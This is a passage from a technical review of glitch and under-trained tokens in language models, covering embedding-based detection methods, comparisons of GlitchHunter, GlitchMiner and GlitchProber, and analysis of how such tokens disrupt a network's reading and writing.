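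In an untied model, training can also affect a token's input and output vectors differently. For example, a model reads control markers like Jamba's but never has to predict them, so their input vectors are well trained while their output vectors get the same updates as those of unused tokens. Land and Bartolo therefore expect that checking the length of input vectors will miss these markers.

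## Finding anomalous tokens from their vectors, and where this fails

Reading a model's token vectors takes seconds, while prompting it about every token takes hours, so researchers have looked for properties of the vectors that identify anomalous tokens. Early proposals used a vector's position relative to the others. Later ones use its length or direction, which follow more directly from how training treats unused tokens.

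### Distance from the centre

In 2023 Rumbelow and Watkins averaged the token vectors in each of three models and measured each token's distance from that average, called the centroid. They expected the glitch tokens to be nearest to it.

| Model | Nearest token | Average distance | Farthest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | " externalToEVA", 1.53 | 3.39 | "SPONSORED", 5.57 |
| GPT-2 XL | "'re", 1.10 | 1.84 | "rawdownload", 3.34 |
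| GPT-J | " attRot", 0.06 | 1.00 | part of a character, 1.31 |

GPT-2 small and GPT-J fit the hypothesis that glitch tokens lie near the centre of the embedding space, but GPT-2 XL shows the opposite pattern. The glitch token " TheNitrome" is 1.54 from the centre in GPT-2 small, less than half the average distance, and 3.32 in GPT-2 XL, almost twice the average. The tokens nearest the centre of GPT-2 XL are common words such as " It", " That" and " There", so a search for central tokens would flag some of the best-trained entries in the vocabulary. *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (2026), which examines 11 models, also describes common, generic tokens as lying near the centroid and having short vectors.

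Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the vectors of unseen tokens stay close to their random starting values, and that these values differed between the three models. This could be true of GPT-J, which has separate input and output embeddings. But each GPT-J vector has 4,096 numbers. If these were typically around 0.02 in size at the start, a common choice, the whole vector had a length of about 1.28. " SolidGoldMagikarp" ended up only 0.063 from the centre, so either GPT-J's starting values were much smaller than usual or weight decay shrank the vector. The suggestion doesn't work for the GPT-2 models because they tie their input and output embeddings, so training moves even unused vectors at every step.

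Within each of the two GPT-2 models, the glitch tokens all lie at almost the same distance from the centre. The distances of the 21 nearest tokens in GPT-2 small differ by only 0.4%, and those of the 20 farthest tokens in GPT-2 XL by 0.6%. Both groups consist almost entirely of control characters, stray bytes and known glitch tokens. One would expect this if training pushes all unused vectors in the same direction. Whether they end up near the centre or far from it would then depend on where the other vectors have gone. Rumbelow and Watkins proposed looking at copies of the models saved during training to find out what happened.

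They also wondered whether being near the centre makes a token harder to repeat, which would explain why GPT-2 XL did best in their copying test. They compared only three models, which differ in both size and training, so the results can't show whether this is the cause.

A central position does help to explain why the same strings kept turning up in their searches. When they listed the nearest neighbours of almost any token, the anomalous tokens appeared. A reader identified this as hubness, the tendency in high-dimensional spaces for a few points to be among the nearest neighbours of very many others. In GPT-J, two ordinary tokens at distance 1.00 from the centre, in directions at right angles, are 1.41 apart. A glitch token 0.06 from the centre is only about 1.00 from each of them. It is therefore closer to most tokens than they are to one another, whatever the strings mean. (The neighbour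 lists used cosine distance, so this arithmetic applies to them only roughly.)

### Interior points

A related claim is that glitch tokens are interior points, which never come out as the most extreme token in any random direction. This would matter for output vectors. Suppose the output vector of token j is a weighted average of other tokens' vectors, with positive weights wₖ that sum to one. Its logit is then the same average of their logits:

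zⱼ = uⱼ · h = Σ wₖ(uₖ · h) = Σ wₖzₖ

An average cannot exceed the largest of its parts, so at temperature 0 the model would never output this token, whatever the prompt.

Sampling random directions is a poor way to establish that a token is interior, as GPT-2 small shows. Its token vectors have 768 numbers, so a random direction typically captures only about 1/28 of a token's distance from the centre. If the vectors point in unrelated directions, the highest score among the 50,257 tokens in a random direction will be about 0.52. A glitch token 1.53 from the centre will typically score about 0.06 and will practically never have the highest score. But in the direction from the centre to that token, it scores 1.53, and only another glitch token is likely to score higher. The token could therefore be a corner of the cloud that random sampling would never find.

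The claim is false for at least one token in GPT-2 XL. The point farthest from the centre of a cloud is always a corner, and in this model that point is "rawdownload", which Rumbelow and Watkins list as anomalous.

GPT-J's glitch tokens are so close to the centre that they may be interior. But GPT-J scores the next token with a separate output table, so the position of a token's input vector doesn't prevent the model from producing it. Land and Bartolo also note that GPT-J's final layer adds a constant (a bias term) to each token's logit. Even a token with an interior output vector could have the highest logit if its constant were large enough.

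### Clusters and GlitchHunter

Li and colleagues claimed that glitch tokens lie close to one another, wherever in the embedding space the group is. They mapped the vectors of Llama2-7b-chat in two dimensions with UMAP, an algorithm designed to keep neighbouring points together. Most of the glitch tokens formed groups on the map. Such maps are weak evidence by themselves, because UMAP always produces a map and can distort the overall arrangement of the vectors.

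Their detection method, GlitchHunter, works with the full vectors:

1. It links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours.
2. An algorithm called Leiden divides this network into groups with dense links.
3. GlitchHunter samples 5% of the tokens in each group, asks the model to repeat them, and keeps only groups in which at least one token fails.
4. It rebuilds the network from the remaining tokens and repeats the process until the set stops shrinking.

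Closer neighbours have stronger links. For a token whose nearest neighbour is at distance ρ, a link of length d has the weight

W = exp(−max(0, d − ρ) / σ)

The nearest neighbour always has a weight of 1. GlitchHunter chooses σ separately for each token so that the weights of its 50 links add up to log₂ 50, or about 5.6. This makes link weights comparable between crowded and sparse regions.

Li and colleagues tested GlitchHunter on eight models. They compared it with a simpler method that uses k-means to divide the vectors into 50 clusters and labels every token in the most central cluster a glitch token. Precision is the share of flagged tokens that are glitch tokens, and recall is the share of all glitch tokens that the method finds.

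| Model | GlitchHunter precision | GlitchHunter recall | Central cluster precision | Central cluster recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 100% | 58.91% | 21.54% | 41.03% |
| GPT-2 XL | 100% | 63.15% | 24.25% | 40.86% |
| Llama2-7b-chat | 100% | 65.03% | 27.40% | 21.89% |
| Llama2-13b-chat | 100% | 65.48% | 32.88% | 13.67% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 100% | 44.68% | 20.91% | 9.64% |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 95.51% | 69.45% | 16.08% | 41.91% |
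| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 100% | 59.09% | 37.53% | 15.10% |
| Vicuna-13B | 100% | 79.83% | 60.54% | 11.32% |
| Average | 99.44% | 63.20% | 30.14% | 24.43% |

The last two columns show the results of a larger test of the centroid hypothesis. Glitch tokens are far more common in the central cluster than elsewhere, but about three quarters of them lie outside it. The result for GPT-2 XL is hard to reconcile with the distances Rumbelow and Watkins reported, which put that model's glitch tokens at the edge.

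GlitchHunter's figures raise some doubts. Its 100% precision in seven models is surprising, because a method that keeps a whole group after one failure in a small sample should also keep some ordinary tokens. Li and colleagues also report a recall of about 39% in every model for a baseline that picks half the vocabulary at random, when it should find about half of the glitch tokens. They may have calculated recall against a list containing tokens that the methods could not select.

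They attribute the false positives in ChatGLM2 to its vocabulary, which is half the size of its predecessor's. They say the smaller vocabulary packed the tokens more densely, since the number of dimensions stayed the same. But fewer tokens in a space of the same size would normally be less densely packed.

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026) later found GlitchHunter much less precise. In *GlitchMiner*, they ran it on ten models and found an average of only 83 glitch tokens among its first 2,000 candidates, or about 4%. On Llama2-7b-chat, which both teams tested, Li and colleagues report 1,494 correct detections and no false positives, while Wu and colleagues report 126 glitch tokens in 2,000 candidates. Wu and colleagues count a token only if the model fails to repeat it in three different prompts, while Li and colleagues count a failure on any of their three tasks. Wu and colleagues' stricter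 definition must account for some of the gap, but the published precision clearly doesn't hold under other ways of testing.

GlitchHunter does save time. By the running times Li and colleagues list for each model, it took an average of 83 minutes, compared with 365 minutes for testing the whole vocabulary. (They give their own average as 73 minutes.)

### How regular token space is

Methods based on neighbours work best if distances mean roughly the same thing throughout the space. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested a common form of this assumption, that the vectors lie on or near a smooth surface, or manifold. If the surface around a token has d dimensions, the number of other tokens within radius r grows in proportion to rᵈ. Plotted on logarithmic axes, this gives a straight line with slope d, and a sudden change of slope indicates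 an irregularity.

Around the token "#" in GPT-2, the slope is about 53, so increasing the radius by 10% multiplies the number of tokens inside it by about 1.1⁵³, or 156. When the slope is this steep, a small change in a token's vector can greatly change its list of nearest neighbours.

Robinson and colleagues found significant irregularities in all four models they tested: GPT-2, Llemma 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. They also tested a looser hypothesis, which allows the slope to fall as the radius grows but not to rise, and only Pythia passed. Llemma and Mistral have identical vocabularies but different irregularities, so the irregularities must depend on training as well as on the token strings.

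An irregular neighbourhood is poor evidence that a token is under-trained. In Pythia, nearly all the tokens with irregular neighbourhoods are word fragments or short strings that mean little by themselves, and so resemble under-trained tokens. But in GPT-2 they are tokens that can only begin a word, and Llemma and Mistral have both kinds. Robinson and colleagues suggest that many irregularities come from words with several meanings, and such words can be very common.

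They also predict that models will give less stable responses to prompts containing irregular tokens, based on a theorem about when irregularities in the input persist in the output. This prediction would need a behavioural test before anyone could use it to find glitch tokens.

### Length and direction

Land and Bartolo start from what training should do to an unused token, and use a different measure depending on whether the model ties its embeddings. In an untied model, they rank tokens by the length of the input vector:

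length of eⱼ = √(eⱼ₁² + eⱼ₂² + …)

The shorter a token's vector, the more reason there is to suspect that the token is untrained. Ranking tokens by vector length requires no known examples of untrained tokens, but its reliability depends on how the developer initialized the vectors and applied weight decay to them.

In a tied model, they use the direction that unused output vectors share. They first choose a set T of tokens that are almost certainly unused, such as reserved slots or rows beyond the end of the vocabulary, and average their output vectors:

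u_ref = (1/|T|) Σ uᵢ, over all i in T

They then calculate the cosine distance between this average and every token's output vector:

Cⱼ = 1 − (uⱼ · u_ref) / (|uⱼ| |u_ref|)

The distance is 0 for a vector that points the same way as the average, 1 for one at right angles to it and 2 for one that points the opposite way. Tokens with the smallest distances are the most suspicious. A person has to choose the reference tokens, so the method is not fully automatic.

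Gemma's vectors are very similar to one another, which could make cosine distance less informative. Land and Bartolo therefore tried two corrections: subtracting the mean of all the vectors and removing the direction along which they vary most. They also tried Euclidean distance from u_ref. For each measure, they counted how many of the most suspicious 2% of tokens failed their strict repetition test.

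| Model | Cosine | Cosine, mean subtracted | Cosine, main direction removed | Euclidean | Input length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R | 306 | 302 | 301 | 309 | – |
| Command R+ | 75 | 79 | 74 | 83 | – |
| Gemma 2B | 3,161 | 3,310 | 2,889 | 3,052 | – |
| Gemma 7B | 800 | 802 | 797 | 800 | – |
| GPT-2 Medium | 49 | 49 | 49 | 49 | – |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 63 | 54 | 63 | 60 | 53 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 177 | 178 | 177 | 179 | 175 |

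No measure is consistently best, and the corrections don't reliably help. The choice of measure matters most in Gemma 2B, where the counts differ by 421. In Mistral, cosine distance finds 10 more tokens than input length, so a search using only length would miss at least that many.

The 2% limit also misses anomalous tokens in some models. In Qwen1.5 32B, 2,450 of the 2,966 candidates (83%) failed the repetition test, as did 3,161 of 5,117 (62%) in Gemma 2B. When most candidates fail, many tokens just below the cut-off probably would too, so the counts for these models are best read as minimums.

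### The check against OLMo's training counts

For OLMo v1.7, Land and Bartolo plotted each measure against how many times each token appeared in the first pass through the training data. All the measures correlated strongly with these counts across ten orders of magnitude.

The repetition test of nearly the whole OLMo vocabulary, described earlier, also shows how sharply the vectors separate failing tokens from passing ones.

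| Tokens tested | Number | Failed repetition | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most suspicious 2% | 993 | 175 | 17.6% |
| The rest | 48,582 | 16 | 0.03% |
| All | 49,575 | 191 | 0.39% |

Tokens in the 2% were more than 500 times as likely to fail as the others. Every token with the lowest values on the measures failed.

The 16 failures whose vectors ranked outside the most suspicious 2% are false negatives. The model could hardly produce these tokens even after being given many copies. This can happen when a token occurs often enough for its input vector to grow, but almost always in the same context. A search that uses only the length of the input vector also misses control markers like Jamba's.

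The repetition test can also mislead. Land and Bartolo describe models so strongly biased toward English that they translate a foreign token instead of copying it. The token then fails the test even though it may be well trained. In such cases, its vectors are a better indication of whether it is well trained than the model's answer.

OLMo v1.7 is a favourable case for using the length of input vectors, because its developers applied weight decay to all embeddings. The earlier OLMo v1 had no such decay, so Land and Bartolo had to use the output vectors instead. The check shows that the method works very well in one model whose training suits it. Repeating the check as thoroughly on other models would require their developers to publish token counts.

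### Very short and very long vectors in gpt-oss

The vectors of gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in 2025, help show whether the Chinese spam phrases in its vocabulary also appeared in its training text.

About 936 rows of the model's embedding table have a length of around 2, including those for reserved markers and the unused bytes F5 to FF. The rows for some English tokens, such as " accordingly" and " code", are longer than 240. The rows for several gambling and pornography phrases have lengths of around 200, among the longest for non-ASCII strings.

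The unused bytes serve as a control. If all the rows were initialized the same way and the model does not tie its embeddings, any other token that never occurred in training should have a row about as short as theirs. The spam phrases have rows about 100 times as long, so they almost certainly occurred in gpt-oss's training text. GPT-4o's training text may have been different.

frontpage, a mirror of the discussion site Hacker News, preserves readers' objections to the original analysis of these lengths. That analysis attributed the short rows to weight decay. One reader replied that developers usually exempt embeddings from decay, and another suggested that the short rows might simply be starting values that never changed. Either could be right, but the comparison with unused bytes doesn't depend on why the rows are short. It only requires training to have treated all unused rows alike.

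The claim that OpenAI trained on adult websites is harder to defend. Readers pointed out that the phrases also appear in content-blocker lists on GitHub and in advertisements attached to pirated material. The vectors don't show which pages the phrases came from.

Length also doesn't measure how often a phrase occurred, because it depends on the variety of contexts, the optimiser, weight decay and later stages of training too. A long vector doesn't guarantee that the model has learned the token. In a test of 49 Chinese tokens with especially long vectors, the larger gpt-oss model failed to translate about half of them in any of four attempts, and a search for short vectors would miss all of these tokens. The exact failure rate is uncertain because some of the reference translations were poor.

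*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) also treats unusual vectors as a sign of frequent training text. It breaks the output matrix of Qwen2.5-1.5B into directions, ordered by how much each contributes. Groups of ethically concerning words stand out in some of the leading directions, and the paper infers that these words were over-represented in training. It contrasts them with glitch tokens, which it attributes to too few occurrences. But the strength of a direction isn't enough to tell the two cases apart, because thousands of unused output vectors that share a direction could also make it prominent. Training counts, or a comparison with rows known to be unused, would be more convincing evidence.

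### GlitchMiner's search for uncertainty

Wu and colleagues object to all methods that start from a pattern in the vectors, because a pattern seen in some models may not appear in others, and tokens that don't fit it remain undetected. Their method, GlitchMiner, instead looks for tokens that make the model uncertain.

GlitchMiner asks the model to repeat a token and supplies the beginning of the answer, up to the opening quotation mark. It then measures the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token:

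H(t) = −Σ p(v) log p(v), over all tokens v in the vocabulary

Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. With three candidates, probabilities of 0.99, 0.005 and 0.005 give an entropy of 0.06, while probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 give 0.83.

Calculating the entropy for every token would mean prompting the model about the whole vocabulary. GlitchMiner instead starts from one token c and considers its 32 nearest neighbours in embedding space. The gradient of the entropy, ∇H(c), indicates how the entropy would change if c's vector moved slightly, which gives an estimate for each neighbour t:

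H(t) ≈ H(c) + ∇H(c) · (eₜ − e_c)

GlitchMiner tests the eight neighbours with the highest estimated entropy. It counts a neighbour as a glitch token only if the model's most probable next token is wrong in all three test prompts. The neighbour with the highest actual entropy becomes the next starting point.

Wu and colleagues compared the methods on ten models by counting the glitch tokens among each method's first 1,000 and 2,000 candidates.

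| Model | Land and Bartolo, 1,000 | GlitchMiner, 1,000 | Land and Bartolo, 2,000 | GlitchMiner, 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 664 | 568 | 935 | 1,164 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 100 | 319 | 186 | 532 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,893 | 1,839 |
| Qwen2-7B | 999 | 1,000 | 1,842 | 1,847 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 678 | 744 | 984 | 1,019 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 623 | 775 | 983 | 1,089 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 393 | 396 | 496 | 516 |
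| Phi-3-mini | 398 | 404 | 489 | 517 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 110 | 219 | 130 | 302 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 574 | 695 | 918 | 976 |
| Average | 553.9 | 612.0 | 885.6 | 980.1 |

GlitchMiner finds 10.7% more glitch tokens than Land and Bartolo's ranking in the first 2,000 candidates, but almost 80% of the difference comes from Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B. The two methods are much closer in the other models, and Land and Bartolo's ranking finds more in Qwen2.5. It also finds more in the first 1,000 candidates for Llama 3.1. Patterns in the vectors therefore generalise better than the objection implies, although they work poorly for Llama 2 and Mistral 7B in this test.

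The two teams are also looking for different things. Land and Bartolo's stricter test confirmed only 20 tokens in the base version of Llama 2 7B, while GlitchMiner found 532 in the chat version. Those 532 must include many tokens that the model can produce but does not rank first, and there is no reason to expect a search for under-trained tokens to find all of these.

Wu and colleagues also describe Land and Bartolo's method as a search for short vectors, but Land and Bartolo recommend using vector length only for models with untied embeddings. The Gemma models tie their embeddings, so if the comparison used vector length for them, it may have understated how well the method works.

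GlitchMiner still relies partly on embedding patterns, because it moves from each token to its neighbours. If glitch tokens lie close together, this alone will lead it from one to the next. Wu and colleagues found that considering more neighbours at each step generally reduced the number of detections, and dropping the local search reduced it sharply. They attribute this to the gradient estimate, which becomes less accurate over longer distances, but clustering would produce the same result. Testing the nearest neighbours without using entropy would show how much proximity and entropy each contribute. The starting point matters little, since random starting tokens gave similar results to the token with the shortest vector.

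Entropy can also miss confident errors. If a model reliably answers "distribute" when asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", its probabilities may be concentrated on the wrong word, which would make the entropy low.

### Models with private weights

None of these searches can run on a model whose developer keeps the weights private. Land and Bartolo tested such models with strings that were under-trained in open models with the same or a related vocabulary. They put the strings in a Python list named "passwords" and asked the model to place each one on its own line without changing it. They found that this prompt produced fewer false positives than others.

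All the tested OpenAI models older than GPT-4o failed on many of the strings. Mistral's "medium" model could not repeat strings that are under-trained in Llama 2, which fits other evidence that Mistral built it from a Llama 2 model. Mistral's "large" model sometimes answered with control markers, which the company later confirmed were part of the tokenizer for another of its models.

For Anthropic's Claude 2, Land and Bartolo had a published tokenizer but no similar open model. They looked for long tokens contained in even longer ones, such as "CandidateFaciNum" in "iCandidateFaciNum", since these are likely to be fragment tokens. Claude 2.1 failed on some of them, but none caused problems in the Claude 3 models, which appear to use a different tokenizer. This approach can confirm individual bad tokens in a private model, but it can't reliably estimate how many there are without the vectors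 or a test of the full vocabulary.

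## What happens inside the network when it reads such a token

To repeat a token, a model has to recognise it in the prompt and then give it the highest logit in the answer. A reading fault means the network cannot recognise the token from its input embedding. A writing fault means it cannot raise the token's logit above the others, even when the token is the right answer. Either fault can occur without the other, especially in an untied model, where reading and writing use different vectors.

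### Reading faults and writing faults

| Reading | Writing | Repeating the string | Defining or translating it | Spelling it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Correct | Correct | Correct if training revealed the letters |
| Works | Fails | Correct only in smaller tokens | Correct | Correct if training revealed the letters |
| Fails | Works | Wrong | Wrong, or guessed from the context | Wrong |
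| Fails | Fails | Wrong | Wrong, or guessed from the context | Wrong |

A researcher can test reading separately from writing by asking what the string means, since the answer need not contain the token. To test writing alone, the researcher can describe the string or supply it in pieces, then record the single token's logit at the point where that token would be correct. The last two rows of the table differ only in this second test.

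*GlitchPatch*, by Tang and colleagues, includes an example of a reading fault. A model described an icon library when asked about "fort awesome", but it described a game about building forts when asked about "fortawesome", which is a single glitch token. It gave a relevant answer again when Tang and colleagues split the same string into smaller tokens. The wrong answer still involved forts, so the token's vector apparently carried some information about the string.

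GPT-3 could sometimes write a glitch token's string, at least in pieces, even though it could not repeat the string when given the token itself. When Rumbelow and Watkins asked it to repeat "龍喚士", it could answer " Dragonbound", another glitch token. This answer was partly right, since the Japanese characters mean roughly "dragon summoner". But when they asked it to repeat " Dragonbound", it always answered "Deity".

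Other replies suggest that the model had trouble writing the string. One reply to " TPPStreamerBot" was "TPP voluntee", which starts correctly but goes wrong at "StreamerBot", itself a glitch token. ChatGPT also cut off some long strings where a shorter glitch token began. A model that got no information from the token would be unlikely to get the first letters right, so these failures probably arose partly when the model tried to write the rest.

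### From the input vector to the first layers

The calculations below are derived from the network's architecture and show how a poor input vector affects its first steps. There seem to be no published measurements of these steps for individual glitch tokens.

GPT-2 first adds a vector for the token's position to the token's own vector. Because GPT-2 ties its input and output embeddings, its unused tokens have vectors that are similar to one another rather than very short. The sum therefore contains the token's position but little information about which unused token it is. If the token's own vector were very short, the sum would consist almost entirely of position information. Llama and many other recent models use rotary position encoding, which leaves the input vector unchanged and rotates the vectors that attention compares. The angle of rotation depends on position.

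Next comes normalisation. A common version divides the vector x by its typical component size:

norm(x) = x / √(|x|²/d + ε)

Here |x| is the vector's length, d is how many numbers it has, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. (A learned scaling of each component follows, which this calculation leaves out.) The length afterwards is

√d / √(1 + dε/|x|²)

With d = 4,096 and ε = 10⁻⁵, the formula gives most vectors a length close to 64. The table applies it to an unused vector whose entries started at around 0.02, after different amounts of weight decay. The last column assumes that the first attention block then adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to x, and gives the token's share of the sum's squared length.

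| Unused input vector | Length before | Length after normalisation | Share of the residual stream after one block |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decay | 1.28 | 63.2 | 62% |
| Decayed to 5% | 0.064 | 19.3 | 0.4% |
| Decayed to 0.1% | 0.00128 | 0.4 | 0.0002% |

Normalisation restores much of the length that moderate decay removes, but only in the copy of the vector that goes into each block. The residual stream keeps the short original. After one block, a decayed vector makes up almost none of the stream, so later layers can use the token's identity only if the first layers have passed it on in another form.

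Attention multiplies the normalised vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The query at one position and the key at another determine how much the first attends to the second, and the value is the information the first receives. If decay has almost erased the vector, all three are close to zero in a model without bias terms. A near-zero query gives every available position almost the same score, so the token's position receives a roughly equal average of the values at those positions. Later positions that attend to the token receive almost nothing from it because its value is also close to zero.

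A random vector that has kept its length produces a query, key and value of ordinary size, but training has never adjusted the matrices that produce them to suit it. Its position therefore sends out a full-strength signal with no particular meaning. The feed-forward block receives the same random direction, and its output is also arbitrary because its units learned to respond to the directions of other tokens.

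The same reasoning shows why copying fails. Suppose a later position gives the token's position an attention weight a, and the attention head applies a matrix M to the normalised vector nⱼ. The direct effect on the logit of token k is

a · (uₖ · Mnⱼ)

For a well-trained token, training can make this largest when k = j, so that the head raises the logit of the token it has read. For a token that never occurred in an untied model's training data, nⱼ and uⱼ come from independent random starting vectors that training never connected. The head therefore raises the correct logit no more than expected by chance, and that logit starts out low because training has pushed it down.

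In a tied model, a token's input and output vectors are the same before normalisation, so an attention head that passes the input vector on unchanged would raise that token's logit. It would also raise the logits of other unused tokens with similar vectors. If their vectors have the same length as the token's and a cosine similarity of 0.9 with it, their logits rise by 90% as much. This could explain why models sometimes answer with a different glitch token.

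### How a network assembles ordinary words

Models can handle unfamiliar input vectors well when the vectors come from their own hidden states. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, studied how Llama 2 7B and three similar models combine several tokens into one word. They ran the model on text containing a word split into several tokens and took the hidden state (the running vector) at the word's last token. They then inserted that vector as a single input in a new prompt and asked the model to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, Llama 2 wrote the full word in 64% of cases, although it had never received such vectors as input. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector produced the full word.

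An input vector can therefore be new to a model without causing a glitch. The vectors in this experiment came from the network's own processing, so they pointed in directions that later layers could interpret, and the model could write the answer in well-trained tokens. An untrained embedding has neither advantage. The same method could separate a failure to read a glitch token from a failure to write it. A researcher could split the token's string into ordinary tokens, take the hidden state at the last one, and substitute it for the glitch token's vector. If the model then repeated the string, the original failure would have been in reading the token.

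Kaplan and colleagues also found which parts of the network assemble a word. In the first two or three layers, a word's last token attends strongly to the tokens before it, and in later layers this attention falls by up to 90%. Feed-forward blocks then add a vector that resembles the whole word. To test whether these additions matter, the researchers split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and removed the additions that represented the full word. The share of words they could recover from the hidden state fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of random additions had almost no effect.

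Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, located the process more precisely with activation patching, which copies one component's output from one run of a model into another. They compared pairs such as "po·or", which Llama 2 assembles well, and "err·or", which it assembles badly. Both words end in the same token, so only attention can bring in information about their different first tokens. Copying the second layer's attention output from the successful run moved the other run an average of 53% of the way towards the successful word. In pairs that shared their first token instead, copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, and copying the feed-forward output closed 53%.

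All twelve models tested use attention and then feed-forward blocks in this way. Models with rotary position encoding need 1 to 5 layers for this, and those with learned position vectors, like GPT-2, need 5 to 10.

A model can fail to assemble a word from its tokens even when every token is well trained. Llama 2 handles "advanced" almost as well when it is split into "ad·vanced" as when it is a single token. After "advance·d", however, it predicts continuations such as "raft", as if the "d" had begun a new word. Misreading a string is therefore weak evidence of a poor embedding unless the string is a single token.

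Information about the assembled word can also replace information about the exact tokens in the hidden states. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes (simple classifiers) to identify the current and previous tokens from hidden states in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers at the last token of a multi-token word or a known name, but not at other tokens.

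This may explain why GPT-3 returned "bsite" as "website". If the network treats a word ending as the end of a whole word, its early layers may keep the word and lose the exact letters. A probe could test this by measuring whether the same drop occurs at "bsite" when it stands alone.

### GlitchProber

The most detailed study of glitch tokens inside the network is *GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024; not the Zhang team that studied Chinese spam tokens). The researchers asked Llama-2-7b-chat to repeat each of its 32,000 tokens at temperature 0, and it failed on 6,425. They then compared activity in every layer for these tokens and for an equal number of randomly chosen normal tokens, recorded during the first pass through the prompt, before the model wrote anything.

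They recorded the attention weights and two parts of the feed-forward block. In Llama 2, this block makes two intermediate vectors from its input, Z₁ and Z₂, and combines them:

output = (σ(Z₁) ⊙ Z₂)W

The function σ turns Z₁ into a "gate", and ⊙ multiplies matching components, so each number in the gate controls how much of the matching number in Z₂ gets through. W is a learned matrix.

In some attention heads, the weights for normal tokens were mostly low and smoothly distributed, while those for glitch tokens were irregular. The feed-forward values for normal tokens formed a compact cluster on a two-dimensional plot, while those for glitch tokens were widely scattered. Two other models showed similar differences. In the example from Qwen-7B-Chat, attention weights were mostly between 0 and 0.2 for normal tokens and between 0.8 and 1 for glitch tokens. The difference was smaller in Mistral-7B-Instruct,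 where typical values were about 0.5 for normal tokens and 0.7 for glitch tokens.

The differences in Llama 2 were largest in layers 19 to 31, near the output. Zhang and colleagues concluded that glitch tokens cause small disturbances early on, which grow as they pass through the network.

GlitchProber uses these differences to detect glitch tokens:

1. It asks the model to repeat a random 10% of the vocabulary and labels each token by the result.
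2. It records attention weights and feed-forward values in selected layers and compresses them to 75 numbers per token.
3. It trains a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for a boundary between two groups, on the labelled tokens.
4. It applies the classifier to the rest of the vocabulary and asks the model to repeat every token that the classifier flags.

This method took an average of 89 minutes across five models, compared with 473 for GlitchHunter and 1,610 for a full search. Average recall was 64%. Precision was guaranteed to be 100% in every model, because the last step removes any flagged token that passes the same kind of test that glitch tokens are defined by failing.

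The results without the last step are a better measure of what the activations reveal. Zhang and colleagues give them as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and reach 1 for a perfect detector. The scores ranged from 0.42 in Gemma 2B to 0.61 in Llama 2. Labelling every token a glitch token would score about 0.20 and 0.33 in those models, so the activations do contain useful information, but they separate the groups much less cleanly than the plots suggest. (With the last step, the average is 0.78 in the main comparison and 0.86 in the abstract and in a test of the method's components.)

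### Repair by adjusting activations

GlitchProber also tries to correct the model's activity while it processes a glitch token. It finds feed-forward units that are active for more than 99% of normal tokens and units that are active for none of them. When the prompt contains a known glitch token, it adds a constant β to the activations of the first group and divides those of the second by a constant α. In Llama 2 it does this in layers 19 to 28, because changes closer to the output made the repair less effective.

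Zhang and colleagues compared this with a simpler version that uses the same α and β for every model.

| Model | Repaired with fixed values | Repaired by GlitchProber |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 59.2% | 62.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 12.9% | 37.6% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 34.7% | 48.1% |
| Gemma-2b-it | 35.3% | 48.8% |
| Yi-6B-Chat | 41.8% | 53.3% |
| Average | 36.8% | 50.1% |

The method doesn't change the model's parameters, but it reduces performance on other tasks. In Llama 2, the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 45.3% to 41.7%, and the share of programming problems solved at the first attempt fell from 12.9% to 10.3%. Fine-tuning the model on 3,000 examples of repetition lowered these scores much further, to 22.9% and 0.9%. In a later comparison on ten newer models, where glitch tokens also included those on which a model failed spelling or length tasks, GlitchProber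 repaired an average of 24.6% of glitch tokens.

GlitchProber's published algorithm calculates α and β once and applies them to every glitch token. The correction is therefore the same whichever string the model should write, so it cannot supply the string's identity. If Llama 2 wrote 4,021 glitch tokens correctly after this kind of adjustment, the network must already have had enough information to identify them.

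The choice of units supports the same conclusion. A unit that is active for almost every normal token cannot show which token the prompt contains. It more likely responds to something that all the prompts share, such as the request to repeat a string. For many tokens, the adjustment may only have made Llama 2 more likely to copy. This would fit the study's large number of failures, compared with the 20 tokens that Land and Bartolo confirmed in the base version of the same model.

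### Causes or symptoms

GlitchProber's repairs show that changing activity in the middle and late layers can change the answer, but not that the problem starts there. If a poor input vector disturbs the middle layers and they then produce the wrong word, correcting those layers will help even though the input vector is still poor.

The differences concentrated in layers 19 to 31 may also be early signs of the wrong answer rather than a small disturbance that has grown. Late layers prepare the next token, and Zhang and colleagues chose their two groups by whether the model went on to answer correctly. A model about to write "I'm sorry" will differ in its late layers from one about to copy a word, whatever the cause.

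The two groups probably differ in other ways too. Glitch tokens include many pieces of code, word fragments and characters from other scripts, whereas random normal tokens include more whole words. Comparing tokens matched for form and length would show how much of the difference remains. The repair also lacks the control Kaplan and colleagues used, which here would mean adjusting an equal number of randomly chosen units.

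Activation patching could locate the fault directly. Busigin and Pinter use a word's single token as the standard and measure how closely the split version approaches it. For a glitch token, the split string would have to be the standard instead. Copying one component at a time from the split run into the glitch run would show where the correct reading first becomes available. If replacing the input vector were enough, the fault would be in how the model reads the token. If the model still failed to produce the single token from a correct state at the end of the string, there would also be a fault in how it outputs the token.

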